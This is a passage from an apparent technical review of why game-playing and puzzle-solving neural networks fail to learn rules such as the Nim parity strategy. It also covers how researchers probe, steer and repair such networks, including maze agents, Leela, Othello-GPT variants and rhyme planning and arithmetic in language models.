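In a 2026 study in *Machine Learning*, Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on three versions of Nim. The smallest starts with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the larger ones add piles of 11 and 13. Their network is an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. The input has a 1 for each object still present and a 0 for each one removed, with a marker between piles. The search ran 50, 60 or 100 simulations per move, increasing with board size.

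The researchers checked whether the policy head's top move was a winning one, and whether the value head gave winning positions a positive score and losing positions a negative one:

| Piles | Possible positions | Policy head's top move | Value head's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | Much better than a random move | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Smaller advantage | Above 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | Almost the same as a random move | About 50% |

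The 90% accuracy with five piles is no better than always predicting a win, because only 384 of the 3,840 positions have a nim-sum of 0. With seven piles, always predicting a win would be right about 94% of the time. The value head does worse than this because self-play labels the winner's positions +1 and the loser's −1, in roughly equal numbers. A network that can't distinguish them learns to output a value near 0, whose sign is close to arbitrary.

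In the five-pile starting position, the policy head gives 97.9% to the winning move, which removes the whole pile of 9. If the pile of 7 is replaced with a pile of 5, the winning move is to reduce the pile of 9 to 2, but the policy head gives 97.4% to reducing it to 1, which loses. The value head correctly rates this move as bad, but after more than four million simulations the search had given the winning move only 0.00021% of its visits, or about nine. In one six-pile position, however, the search gave the winning move 99.1% of its visits despite the move's poor initial ranking.

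In the seven-pile starting position, the policy head gives nearly equal probability to every move, and the value head rates the resulting positions close to 0. Two of the three winning moves received 1.15% and 0.65% of the search's four million visits. The third is to take 3 from the pile of 9, but Zhou and Riis list it as taking 7, so their table doesn't show how often the search tried it.

The programs still got better at beating their earlier versions, although with seven piles this progress stalled after about 420 rounds of training. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish a champion, which wins from the standard starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position. For example, if a game starts with one pile of 2 and 100 piles of 1, taking both objects from the pile of 2 wins, because an even number of piles remain and every later move removes one whole pile. A network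 can become a champion by memorising that opening move. An expert must also find the best move when there is a pile of 2 and any number of piles of 1, which depends on whether that number is odd or even.

Parity can mislead strong chess networks too. Zhou and Riis built a chess position in which the pawn moves on one side imitate a small Nim-like game. Leela's policy head gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%. Its value head correctly gave the winning move a 90.3% chance of winning, and the search found that move within a few visits. In seven-pile Nim, the value head doesn't help the search in this way.

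### What a network can represent and what training finds

Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to a "representational bottleneck", but their main experiment is better evidence about training than about representation, because the network that failed was an LSTM, a type that can represent the rule, at least on boards this small. An LSTM could compute the nim-sum by reading the piles in order and combining each one with the total so far. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) works out this procedure in detail, with a second pass over the piles to choose the move.

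A small network can also play perfectly if someone designs its weights. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network with 4,323 parameters that plays with three piles of up to seven objects each. The network agrees with a perfect player in all 512 positions.

Riis proves a limit on representation, but only for networks with a fixed number of layers, yes-or-no inputs, and weights and thresholds from a small fixed set. The proof uses positions like the example with the pile of 2, where choosing the right move amounts to computing a parity. To do this for every number of piles, these networks must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of piles. Riis points out that ordinary networks, including those in the experiments, fall outside this class. The theorem therefore can't explain a failure on seven piles.

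Zhou and Riis replaced the five-pile network with a lookup table that stores a separate policy and value for every position, and trained it with the same self-play procedure. The table's policy reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. Self-play with search can therefore produce useful training targets on this board, but the network fails to generalise from them. This result may not carry over to seven piles, where self-play would have to visit hundreds of thousands of positions to fill the table.

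In the other control, each player could take objects only from their own piles. The best strategy is then to take one object at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds. This shows that the training program and its board encoding work. It is weaker evidence that parity is the obstacle, because "take one" is also much simpler than the parity strategy in every other respect.

Networks have also done poorly at Nim when trained on correct moves. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) trained networks to predict optimal Nim moves on boards of 5 to 15 piles, and most scored below 20%. That test adjusted only the input and output layers, so a fully trained network might do better. Riis trained all the weights of a small network on correct moves for boards with 20 piles of up to 15 objects, and it chose a winning move only about 8% of the time. A random legal move would succeed about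 7% of the time, since about 10 of the roughly 150 legal moves on boards of this size win.

### Adding the previous position

Riis then gave a network of the same design the previous position as well as the current one. This makes the task much easier if the opponent has just moved from a position with a nim-sum of 0, because the network can find the new nim-sum from the one pile that changed instead of combining all of them. Suppose the first player has left 1, 4 and 5, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. The old and new sizes of that pile combine without carrying to 101 + 100 = 001, or 1, which is also the nim-sum of the whole new board. The player must now make a change of the same size, which means removing the pile of 1.

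Riis generated a million examples and used 800,000 of them for training. For each example, a perfect player moved to a position with a nim-sum of 0, and then a random move gave the position to solve. These are the network's scores on new examples from a single training run:

| Passes through the training data | Winning moves chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% |
| 23 | 53.8% |
| 45 | 87.6% |
| 67 | 98.9% |
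| 178 | 99.998% |

Riis also examined the network's mistakes and found a pattern that an accuracy score alone would not have revealed. After 23 passes, the network chose a losing move in 46,206 of 100,000 test positions, and in all but two of these its change to the pile was wrong only in the ones digit. It had learned the three higher digits almost perfectly but had not yet learned the last one.

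The network that received only the current position did much worse, even though both networks had perfect labels, which suggests that the main obstacle was combining information from many piles. But the remedy works only if the previous nim-sum was 0. Copying the size of the opponent's change restores the earlier nim-sum, so it maintains a winning strategy but can't find the first winning move. An untrained program in self-play rarely leaves its opponent a nim-sum of 0, and Riis does not show that a program would learn the rule through self-play.

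Simulated games can supply the missing information in another way. If both players always take one object, the number of moves equals the number of objects. The winner then shows whether that number is odd, which determines the last binary digit of the nim-sum. Similar rules, in which players take 2, 4 or 8 objects at a time where possible, give the other digits. Riis trained a network to imitate four such rules, and a simple program that combined the results correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost. It did so even though, for two of the four rules, the network's simulated games had the wrong winner in about 26% of positions.

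### Learning from a perfect player

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tested whether better labels help in Chomp and Connect Four. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. In Connect Four, players try to line up four of their own discs.

AlphaZero's method did well on square Chomp boards. In the published games on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards, the network first takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. When the opponent then moves in one, the network makes the same move in the other. The row and column work like two equal Nim piles, so the network only has to compare their lengths. The rectangular boards in the study have no such simple strategy, and the network's first move on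 them was wrong in every test game.

Kong and colleagues added a third term to the usual training loss. This term penalises the network for giving low probability to the best moves, as computed by an exact solver. The network, the search and the value targets stayed the same.

| | Chomp, 9 by 10 | Chomp, 10 by 11 | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct moves, self-play alone | 60.9% | 47.4% | 78.5% |
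| Correct moves, with the solver's labels | 94.8% | 100% | 84.9% |
| Perfect games, with the solver's labels | 34 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Correct moves in random positions, with the solver's labels | 34 of 34 | 29 of 35 | 43 of 56 |

With self-play alone, the networks played no perfect matches in any of the three games. On the 10 by 11 Chomp board, the network trained with the solver's labels became what Zhou and Riis call a champion but not an expert, because it played perfectly from the opening position but still made mistakes in positions that such play would avoid. In Connect Four, training with the labels delayed the average first mistake from about the second move to about the sixth.

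The improvement in Chomp shows that the same network can represent much better play than it learned through self-play. Kong and colleagues suggest that the self-play targets are too weak, partly because a player in a lost position sometimes wins after the opponent's mistake, so the game's result mislabels the position. But this happened to 14.0% of lost positions on the 9 by 10 board with the solver's labels and only 3.1% without them, so wrong results can't be the whole explanation. Training for Chomp was also short, at 10 rounds of 700 games, and more self-play might have closed part of the gap.

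The Chomp network did not improve when given the three most recent positions. It chose correct moves 48.3% of the time on the smaller rectangular board and 46.3% on the larger one. Kong and colleagues point out that a Nim move changes one number, while a Chomp move can remove a block of squares and affect many later options. Their network also had to learn from self-play, without Riis's guarantee that the previous position was lost for the opponent.

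The two remedies suggest that the failures have different causes. In Riis's version of Nim, perfect labels were not enough, and the network also needed the previous position. In Chomp, extra positions had no effect, but better labels removed most of the errors.

### Looking for a rule the network may not have learned

These explanations came from mathematics and from comparing the networks' moves with perfect play, not from examining activations. Interpretability could show whether a network never computes the nim-sum, combines only some of the piles, or computes the nim-sum but fails to use it. The other methods can't distinguish these failures when they produce the same mistakes.

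A probe might show whether the network computes parity. With many properties, a powerful probe can learn to compute the property itself rather than read it from the network. Parity is hard for a probe to learn from the raw piles, for the same reason it is hard for the network, so a successful probe would be good evidence that the network had computed it. A failed probe would be much weaker evidence that it had not. If the network stored the parity of the first ten piles in one direction and that of the last ten in another, it would have done nearly all of the computation. But no weighted sum of the two gives the parity of the whole board, so a linear probe would score no better than chance.

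Researchers could therefore probe for partial results. An LSTM reads the piles in order, so they could check whether its memory after each pile contains the nim-sum so far. The two five-pile positions described earlier are a good place to start, because they differ only in the fourth pile. In both, the winning move reduces the pile of 9 to the nim-sum of the first four piles. That nim-sum is 0 in the starting position, and the network correctly reduced the pile to 0. In the other position it is 2, but the network reduced the pile to 1. If a probe of this second position finds 2 in the memory after the fourth pile, the network makes its error when it turns the nim-sum into a move. If the probe finds 1, the error comes earlier. If it finds neither, the network may be using some other rule.

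An intervention would then test whether the network uses what the probe found. If the first two piles are 1 and 2, they have the same nim-sum as 0 and 3. Researchers could take two boards that differ only in those piles and swap the network's memory between them just after it reads the second pile. A network that relies on a running nim-sum should give the same evaluation after the swap, whereas one that memorises positions probably would not.

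Any negative result also needs a check that the method can detect the rule when it is present. Researchers could run this check on the hand-built three-pile network or on Riis's trained network with two positions as input. They could also compare saved versions of Riis's network, which gets the ones digit wrong in almost half of the positions after 23 passes but almost never by 178. If a probe could already read the correct digit from the earlier version, the later training must have taught the network to use it. Riis writes that explaining the change still requires internal probes, interventions and repeated training runs, and nobody seems to have published such experiments on these networks.

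A complete account of the activations would describe only what the network had learned. Explaining why it did not learn the rule requires experiments on training. For example, researchers could start self-play from a network whose weights already encode perfect play. If the network kept the rule, the difficulty would be in learning it from random weights. If it lost the rule, they could track the partial nim-sums during training to see which part disappeared first.

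## Using the findings to repair, redirect or build networks

Someone who knows how a network chooses its moves should be able to change how it plays. To change networks, researchers have scaled existing weights, edited the activations that represent a goal, and had language models write new weights without training. People have also used such knowledge to improve their own play, as when four grandmasters studied concepts from AlphaZero.

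### Longer routes in Sokoban

The Sokoban network builds a route by passing activity from square to square. On a 40 by 40 board the activity fades after 10 to 15 squares, because the network learned weights just strong enough for 10 by 10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights that update its memory by a constant.

A toy calculation shows why the size of the constant matters. If each square passes on 80% of the activity it receives, only 0.1% is left after 30 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 makes each square pass on 96%, which leaves 29% after 30 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 makes each square pass on 112%, so the activity grows with distance. The real network limits how large its activations can get, but stray activity could still spread, and the negative values might no longer be enough to cancel blocked routes.

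The paper is inconsistent about which factor solved the 40 by 40 level. The main text gives 1.4, the figure mentioned earlier, but the appendix gives 1.2. The appendix also shows that with 1.4 the network got stuck on a level of this kind, and that its planned route ran in a loop while activity elsewhere changed chaotically. The appendix describes the experiment in more detail, so 1.2 is probably correct.

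The tests covered only two hand-made designs, the zigzag corridor and the level with a dead end. The original network solved the level with a dead end at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. On much larger boards, activity faded even with the scaled weights. The network's output layers accept only 10 by 10 boards, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that chooses the next action. On ordinary boards, the probe predicts the network's action correctly 77.9% of the time.

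Understanding the mechanism helped the researchers choose the right kind of repair, but they still had to find the details by trial. From their account, the kernels of the path channels seem the natural target, but scaling only those worked less well than scaling all the weights that update the memory. The repair worked for long routes up to a certain length. It is unknown whether it makes ordinary play worse, because Taufeeque and colleagues give no solve rate for normal levels with the scaled weights.

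### Maze agents that head for the corner

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. One network was trained only on mazes with the cheese in the 5 by 5 block of squares in the top-right corner. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode. An agent that looked for cheese and one that just went to the top right would have earned similar rewards, so training did little to favour the first over the second. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes walks past it to the corner. This kind of failure, in which an agent can still navigate the maze but goes to the wrong place, is called goal misgeneralisation.

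*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after accounting for the number of steps, so the agent seems to be drawn to cheese that looks close.

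To find where the network represents the cheese, they looked at a layer about halfway through, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. In 11 of these channels, the activity followed the cheese when they moved it around the maze. They then replaced those channels' activations with ones from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, but also a little other information.

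Mini and colleagues could often send the agent to a square of their choice by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at the matching point of one channel. To measure this control, they removed the cheese and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where the p's are the probabilities of the n steps on the direct path to the chosen square. On 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695, the agent has about a 3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong step, although it can recover from a detour. Squares far from its usual route to the corner were the hardest to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track it.

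None of this fixed the original fault. Repairing the agent would mean strengthening the pull of the cheese or weakening that of the corner, and attempts to do either failed. Mini and colleagues calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

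The edits gave partial control over the agent in a class of mazes, but also made it ignore real cheese. A simpler remedy would be to retrain the agent with cheese placed anywhere in the maze, which would remove the ambiguity in its reward. Researchers would only need to notice the behaviour to do this, without finding the channels.

### Writing the weights directly

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra could write and repair small networks when given their weights as text, which they call weight-space programming. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises their results and repeats the main experiments with another model, Claude Opus 5.5. In a miniature version of the Atari game Breakout, a network written by Astra scored 517, while one trained for 500 million steps scored 25. In another game, Seaquest, the trained network scored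 89 and Astra's scored 53.

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, by Eduardo Garrido Merchán, is the source of the small Nim network that plays perfectly. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that network and nine others. It turned the rules of each game into units that test conditions. For example, if a, b and c are each 1 for yes and 0 for no, the unit

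max(0, a + b + c − 2)

outputs 1 only if all three conditions hold. Each possible move then gets a score. An immediate win counts at least a hundred times as much as the next priority, so lesser considerations can't outweigh it. In the smaller games, an exhaustive solver found every position where these priorities chose a wrong move, and the model added a unit for each one to force the right move.

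Nim needed no such exceptions. Two units are enough to add binary digits a and b without carrying:

max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)

This gives 1 if exactly one of the digits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Connect Four on a 4 by 5 board with three in a row to win needed exceptions for 751 of 104,399 positions, and Othello on a 4 by 4 board needed them for 2,537 of 45,387. In six small games, the finished networks played perfectly from every position.

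The standard boards have too many positions for a list of exceptions. The two chess endgames were small enough for one, but there the model relied on general rules:

| Game | Little or no planning needed | Planning needed |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, standard board | Won at least 99.5% of games against random moves | Won 0 of 800 against a four-ply search |
| Othello, standard board | Won 86.3% to 87.5% of games against random moves | Won 0 of 800 against a three-ply search |
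| King and rook against king | Found 84.9% of mates in one | Gave mate in 0.57% of 3,000 games |
| King and queen against king | Found 100% of mates in one | Gave mate in 9.13% of 3,000 games |

In the rook endgame, only 7% of the network's moves brought mate closer, and it lost the rook for nothing in more than half of its games. The search programs used their own formulas to evaluate positions, so some of the difference in Connect Four and Othello may come from better evaluation.

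Some networks that other language models wrote from the same instructions won games against search. Those by Claude Opus 5 won 26.55% of Connect Four games and 32.90% of Othello games against four-ply searches, though they did worse against deeper ones. Opus 5's rook-endgame network with general rules forced mate from 8.66% of the 175,168 positions. Its second network, which stored the distance to mate for every position, forced mate from all of them. A network can therefore play this endgame perfectly in a single pass, but the models did not find compact rules for doing so. Part of the difficulty is translating a strategy into weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that language models writing strategies for miniature Atari games succeeded with program code before they succeeded with weights.

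These networks start from the rules of a game rather than from findings about a trained network, so building them does not test whether interpretability helps. Repairs to trained networks come closer to testing this. Astra fixed a policy that drove a simulated car into a ramp and stalled. After Astra changed about 6,000 of the policy's 171,664 weights, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. In *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved the same problem by changing 387 weights.

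Kundu had Opus 5.5 repair two other control policies that had never succeeded. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, the success rate rose to 100%. In LunarLander, where the craft had hovered without landing, it rose to 85.6%. But both repaired networks implement textbook controllers, so Opus 5.5 may have replaced each faulty strategy with one it had learned in training instead of correcting a particular mistake.

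In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) tested reading a network separately from repairing it, using networks of 1,218 weights that play repeated games. A midsize language model correctly worked out the network's strategy in 62 of 66 replies. But when the network's output had been altered in one place, the model repaired only 4 of 18 cases. It typically changed only one of the two entries that needed changing. Even for networks this small, knowing what a network does is evidently not enough to repair it.

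### Attention designed for the chessboard

Many transformers weaken attention between items that are far apart, which suits language and images. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) argues that this does not suit chess, where distance on the board is a poor guide to which squares affect each other. A bishop on a1, for example, can attack a piece on h8, in the opposite corner.

Monroe and colleagues let the network learn which squares to connect and change those connections with the position. The network compresses the whole board into a short vector and uses it to mix learned templates, each with one number for every ordered pair of squares. It adds the mixture to the ordinary attention scores before converting those scores into weights. This lets an attention head strengthen the connections along a rook's lines when there is a rook on the board, or weaken long-range connections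 when pawns block the position.

The whole architecture, of which this is one part, added more than 100 rating points to Leela's strength. A player with a 100-point advantage can expect to score about 64%. The new architecture therefore improved the network's general ability, with no reported harm to ordinary play.

This design seems to have come from engineering intuition, because its developers justify it by how chess pieces move, not by anything they found inside a network. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied for look-ahead already had a similar component, smolgen, which Sandmann and colleagues describe as also compressing the board into one vector and using it to adjust the attention scores. The design therefore came before that study, which ignored smolgen and analysed only the combined attention weights. Monroe and colleagues found only later that the geometric part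 of attention adapts mainly to broad features, such as whether the game is in the opening or the endgame.

The design of Monroe and colleagues' network helped interpretability more than interpretability influenced the design. The network gives each square its own vector and scores each move from its starting and landing squares. They chose this design partly because it fits the game, but it also makes the network easier to study, since researchers can link an activation or an attention weight to a particular square.

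### Repairs that came from play or mathematics

KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training because KataGo had lost games involving them, not because of anything found in its activations. This fixed only the known kinds of ring. Riis's remedy for Nim, which gives the network the previous position as well as the current one, came from mathematics. It worked for a wider class of positions, covering nearly all those in which the opponent has just moved from a lost position.

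One repair to Leela combines interpretability with further training. Sandmann and colleagues had found that Leela's middle layers sometimes rank a winning move first, but the final layers then replace it with a safer one. They recovered most of these wins by steering the network against safe play. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) took these findings as one reason to expect that training on the results of games would restore such moves. They worked with a newer and larger Leela network.

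They had the network play against itself without search and rewarded it for good results. To stop it from settling on a single line of play, they added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network had considered promising:

penalty = sum over all moves of P(old) × ln(P(old) / P(new))

If the original network gave a move 20% and the new one gives it 1%, that move adds 0.2 × ln 20, or about 0.6, to the penalty. A fall from 1% to 0.05% is also twentyfold but adds only 0.03. The new network therefore incurs little penalty for dropping moves that the original already gave a low probability.

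After about 2,000 training steps, the share of puzzles the network solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength without search stayed the same or increased slightly. In 71% of the original network's failures, the winning move was its second choice, and training could move some of these to first place. Training recovered none of the winning moves that the original network had given less than about 5% probability.

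Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version on puzzles alone. It improved the most at tactics of any version they tested but lost about 260 rating points, which gives it an expected score of about 18% against the original. A repair that greatly improves play in the positions it targets can therefore make the network a much weaker player overall.

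## Whether the same methods reveal flexible reasoning

Nearly all the networks so far play a single game. Language models handle a much wider range of problems, including mathematics, programming and science.

A model that answers correctly might rely on a few general procedures that work on almost any problem, or on an enormous number of narrow rules that together cover most of the problems it is given. The two would fail on different problems. The question is whether methods tested on games can show which one a model uses.

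### Larger mazes

Maze-solving networks have generalized to larger problems more convincingly than any game-playing network described above. They are recurrent, so they apply the same layers repeatedly and can run for longer on a bigger maze. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) reports that such networks, trained on small mazes with 20 iterations, solved about half of a set of large mazes, and more when they ran for longer.

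In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) studied a later network of this kind, DT-Net, which learned only from 9 by 9 mazes. It solved every test maze, up to 99 by 99, when run for 3,000 iterations. DT-Net needed only more iterations to solve larger mazes, whereas the Sokoban network solved its 40 by 40 level only after researchers strengthened its weights.

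In every training maze, the start also had only one exit, and there were no loops. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starts with several exits, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. When they added loops, accuracy fell steeply. More iterations did not help in either case.

DT-Net's failures on mazes with loops suggest that it had learned dead-end filling, a simple way to solve a maze. The method blocks every square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and repeats this until only the route is left. A side branch five squares long disappears in five rounds. Larger mazes have longer branches and need more rounds, which would explain why DT-Net needs more iterations on them. But every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling never removes a loop.

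DT-Net leaves loops in its answers too. On 143,000 mazes of different sizes, with and without loops, its output matched dead-end filling's exactly 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong. This account predicts failures as well as successes, which few accounts of game-playing networks do. But it doesn't explain why DT-Net has trouble when the start has several exits, since dead-end filling doesn't have that problem. The comparison also used only outputs, and two procedures can give the same answers by different steps.

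Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9 by 9 mazes that included some loops. Even a very small proportion of loops raised overall accuracy sharply. But these networks were worse at generalizing to larger mazes, and the researchers could not match the networks' answers to any known algorithm.

On 98 of 100 mazes measuring 49 by 49, DT-Net's activations ended up alternating between two states, and its answers were still right. Earlier researchers had suggested that such networks succeed because their activations settle into a fixed state that encodes the solution. Another network, PI-Net, always settled but made mistakes on the larger mazes. Researchers therefore can't tell from settled activations that a network has found the answer.

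### Several sets of rules in one network

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers of the same size as Othello-GPT on two games at once. Each network saw 20 million random games of each kind, without being told which was which. Besides ordinary Othello, they used three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour. If a move traps three discs, the middle one stays as it was.
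- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player may move next to any disc of their own colour.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

The networks learned one shared board representation for both games. Chawla and colleagues trained probes on one game and used their directions to edit the network's board while it played the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits made with probes trained on the game being played. For Othello and Iago, the network had learned the same board with two sets of names. The two games' probe directions looked unrelated at first, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation of one set raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment.

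Many openings are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but leave different discs on the board, so the network has to weigh two sets of legal replies. Chawla and colleagues found that a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network marks the squares that differ between the two games. One attention head in the next layer passes this information on, and the feed-forward layer after that head uses it to favour one game's moves.

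The test of this circuit used moves that are legal in only one of the two games. Before any intervention, 48% of the probability on such moves went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Steering the circuit raised this share to 68% or cut it to 1%, depending on the direction, while steering the next most important head in the same layer had no effect. Ablating the circuit, the part of the network that chooses the rules, would barely change an average accuracy score, because 96.4% of the network's probability stayed on legal moves. But it raised the probability of moves that are legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%.

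With Othello and DelFlank, the network chose between the games much earlier. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal Othello after ten moves, so tracking both boards would barely improve the network's performance in training. On sequences that are legal in both games, probes in the fifth layer read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%.

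These networks can learn several rule sets and use most of the same internal components for each, and researchers can find the part that switches between them. But both rule sets in the experiment were in the training data. To test flexible reasoning, researchers would need to see what the network does with a rule set it wasn't trained on, such as a third way of flipping discs.

### A puzzle that is too easy

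In the 15 puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a 4 by 4 grid with one empty square until the tiles are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language-style network on a million solutions written by a conventional program. Each solution lists the starting board and then the tile that moves at each step. The network solved 99.9% of 3,000 new scrambled boards, and on 2,996 of them it made exactly the same moves as the program would have. The puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements, so the network can't have memorised the answers.

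Bhatia then gave it a board one move away from the solution. The network made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that was stuck. It failed in the same way on an already solved board, where it only had to output the symbol for "finished". It assigned its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%.

Bhatia's explanation is that random boards are almost never this easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles probably included none. But every training solution passes through such boards near the end. The network had learned to make the last move correctly after a long list of earlier moves, but failed when it started from the same kind of board. Its choice of move therefore depends on how it received the board as well as on where the tiles are. The copy of Othello-GPT trained on championship games had a similar fault, allowing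 different moves on the same board after different openings.

Probes could locate the error. A researcher would take the board one move from the end of a long solution and present it to the network as a new puzzle. If a probe decoded the tiles correctly in both cases, the error would be in how the network chooses a move. If the probe decoded them incorrectly only in the new puzzle, the network would be failing to build the board from the starting list.

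### Climbing a tree

Other small worlds besides games also have exact rules. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, taught a six-layer transformer to find routes through branching diagrams called trees. The network receives a shuffled list of the links between a tree's 16 numbered points, along with the top point and a goal, and has to output the route from the top to the goal. It got the entire route right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

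Going down a tree means guessing at every fork, but each point has only one parent, so it is easier to start at the goal and climb. The network does this. Suppose the links include 1→4, 4→7 and 7→9, the goal is 9 and the route starts at 1:

1. The first layer attaches each point's parent to it, so that the entry for 9 also records 7. It also copies the goal, 9, to the place where the network will predict the next step.
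2. The second layer looks up 9 and copies its parent, 7.
3. The third layer looks up 7 and copies 4.
4. The fourth layer looks up 4 and copies 1, which is where the route starts. The next step is therefore 4.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of patching that tests what a component's output means as well as whether the component matters. If the third layer copies the point two links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same point in that position, however much they differ elsewhere. When they swapped outputs between such trees, the network kept nearly all of its performance on routes of up to five links.

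The network can climb at most five links from the goal because only five layers remain after the first. For longer routes, it also climbs from several other points at the same time and stores these partial routes in parts of the input that it no longer needs. It then joins them to the route from the goal. Replacing the stored partial routes had no effect on routes of up to four links, a minimal effect at five and a large effect beyond that. When this is not enough, the last two layers use a heuristic that favours points with further links below them, since a dead end is unlikely to be on the way to a distant goal.

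This network's procedure is general in the sense that it applies the same operation to whatever links the input lists. However, the network has a fixed depth and relies on stored guesses for cases the procedure can't reach. Brinkmann and colleagues say that their findings do not support the claim that transformers can reason in general.

### Rhymes and sums in language models

Researchers have used similar methods on models that people use. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced sparse features through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. In one example, the model writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". Anthropic writes that its researchers had expected the model to compose word by word without much forethought.

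Instead, features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. They also influenced earlier words in the second line, such as "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They then activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended the line with that word. The evidence for plans in the Sokoban network is similar, since editing the stored route also changed what the network did next. A planned rhyme is simpler, though, because it fixes one future word and does not have to still work after an opponent replies.

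Other language models may not plan in the same way. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families on rhyming couplets. In all three families, linear probes could detect information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, more easily in larger models. But patching showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information, so the probe results alone were not enough to show that a model plans its rhymes.

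Arithmetic is a better test of general procedures because children learn one that works for numbers of any length. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looks for such a procedure in four language models, including Llama3-8B. It reports that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers produce most of the answer.

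Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as an even first number. Each slightly raises the score of the answers that fit its rule, and 158 ends up with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When they ablated all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

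The sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score, so missing rules don't explain the errors. The researchers also checked earlier versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, and found no sign that it had once used a different method. Their conclusion may not hold for all models, because the ones they studied treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method.

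Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds with several partial rules at once. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimates that the answer is near 92, while another finds that the sum ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. But Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a list of astronomical measurements, it helped predict when an observation would end. In a citation to the 36th volume of the journal *Polymer*, it helped produce the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

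A model can therefore use a rule in many contexts even if the rule computes something narrow. Othello-GPT's neuron for discs on B4 and C4 is narrow in both computation and use, since it works on one part of one board. The "6 plus 9" feature is closer to a subroutine that other parts of the model can use. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model detects that a citation requires addition, and that step may account for most of the flexibility.

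### What games supply and language lacks

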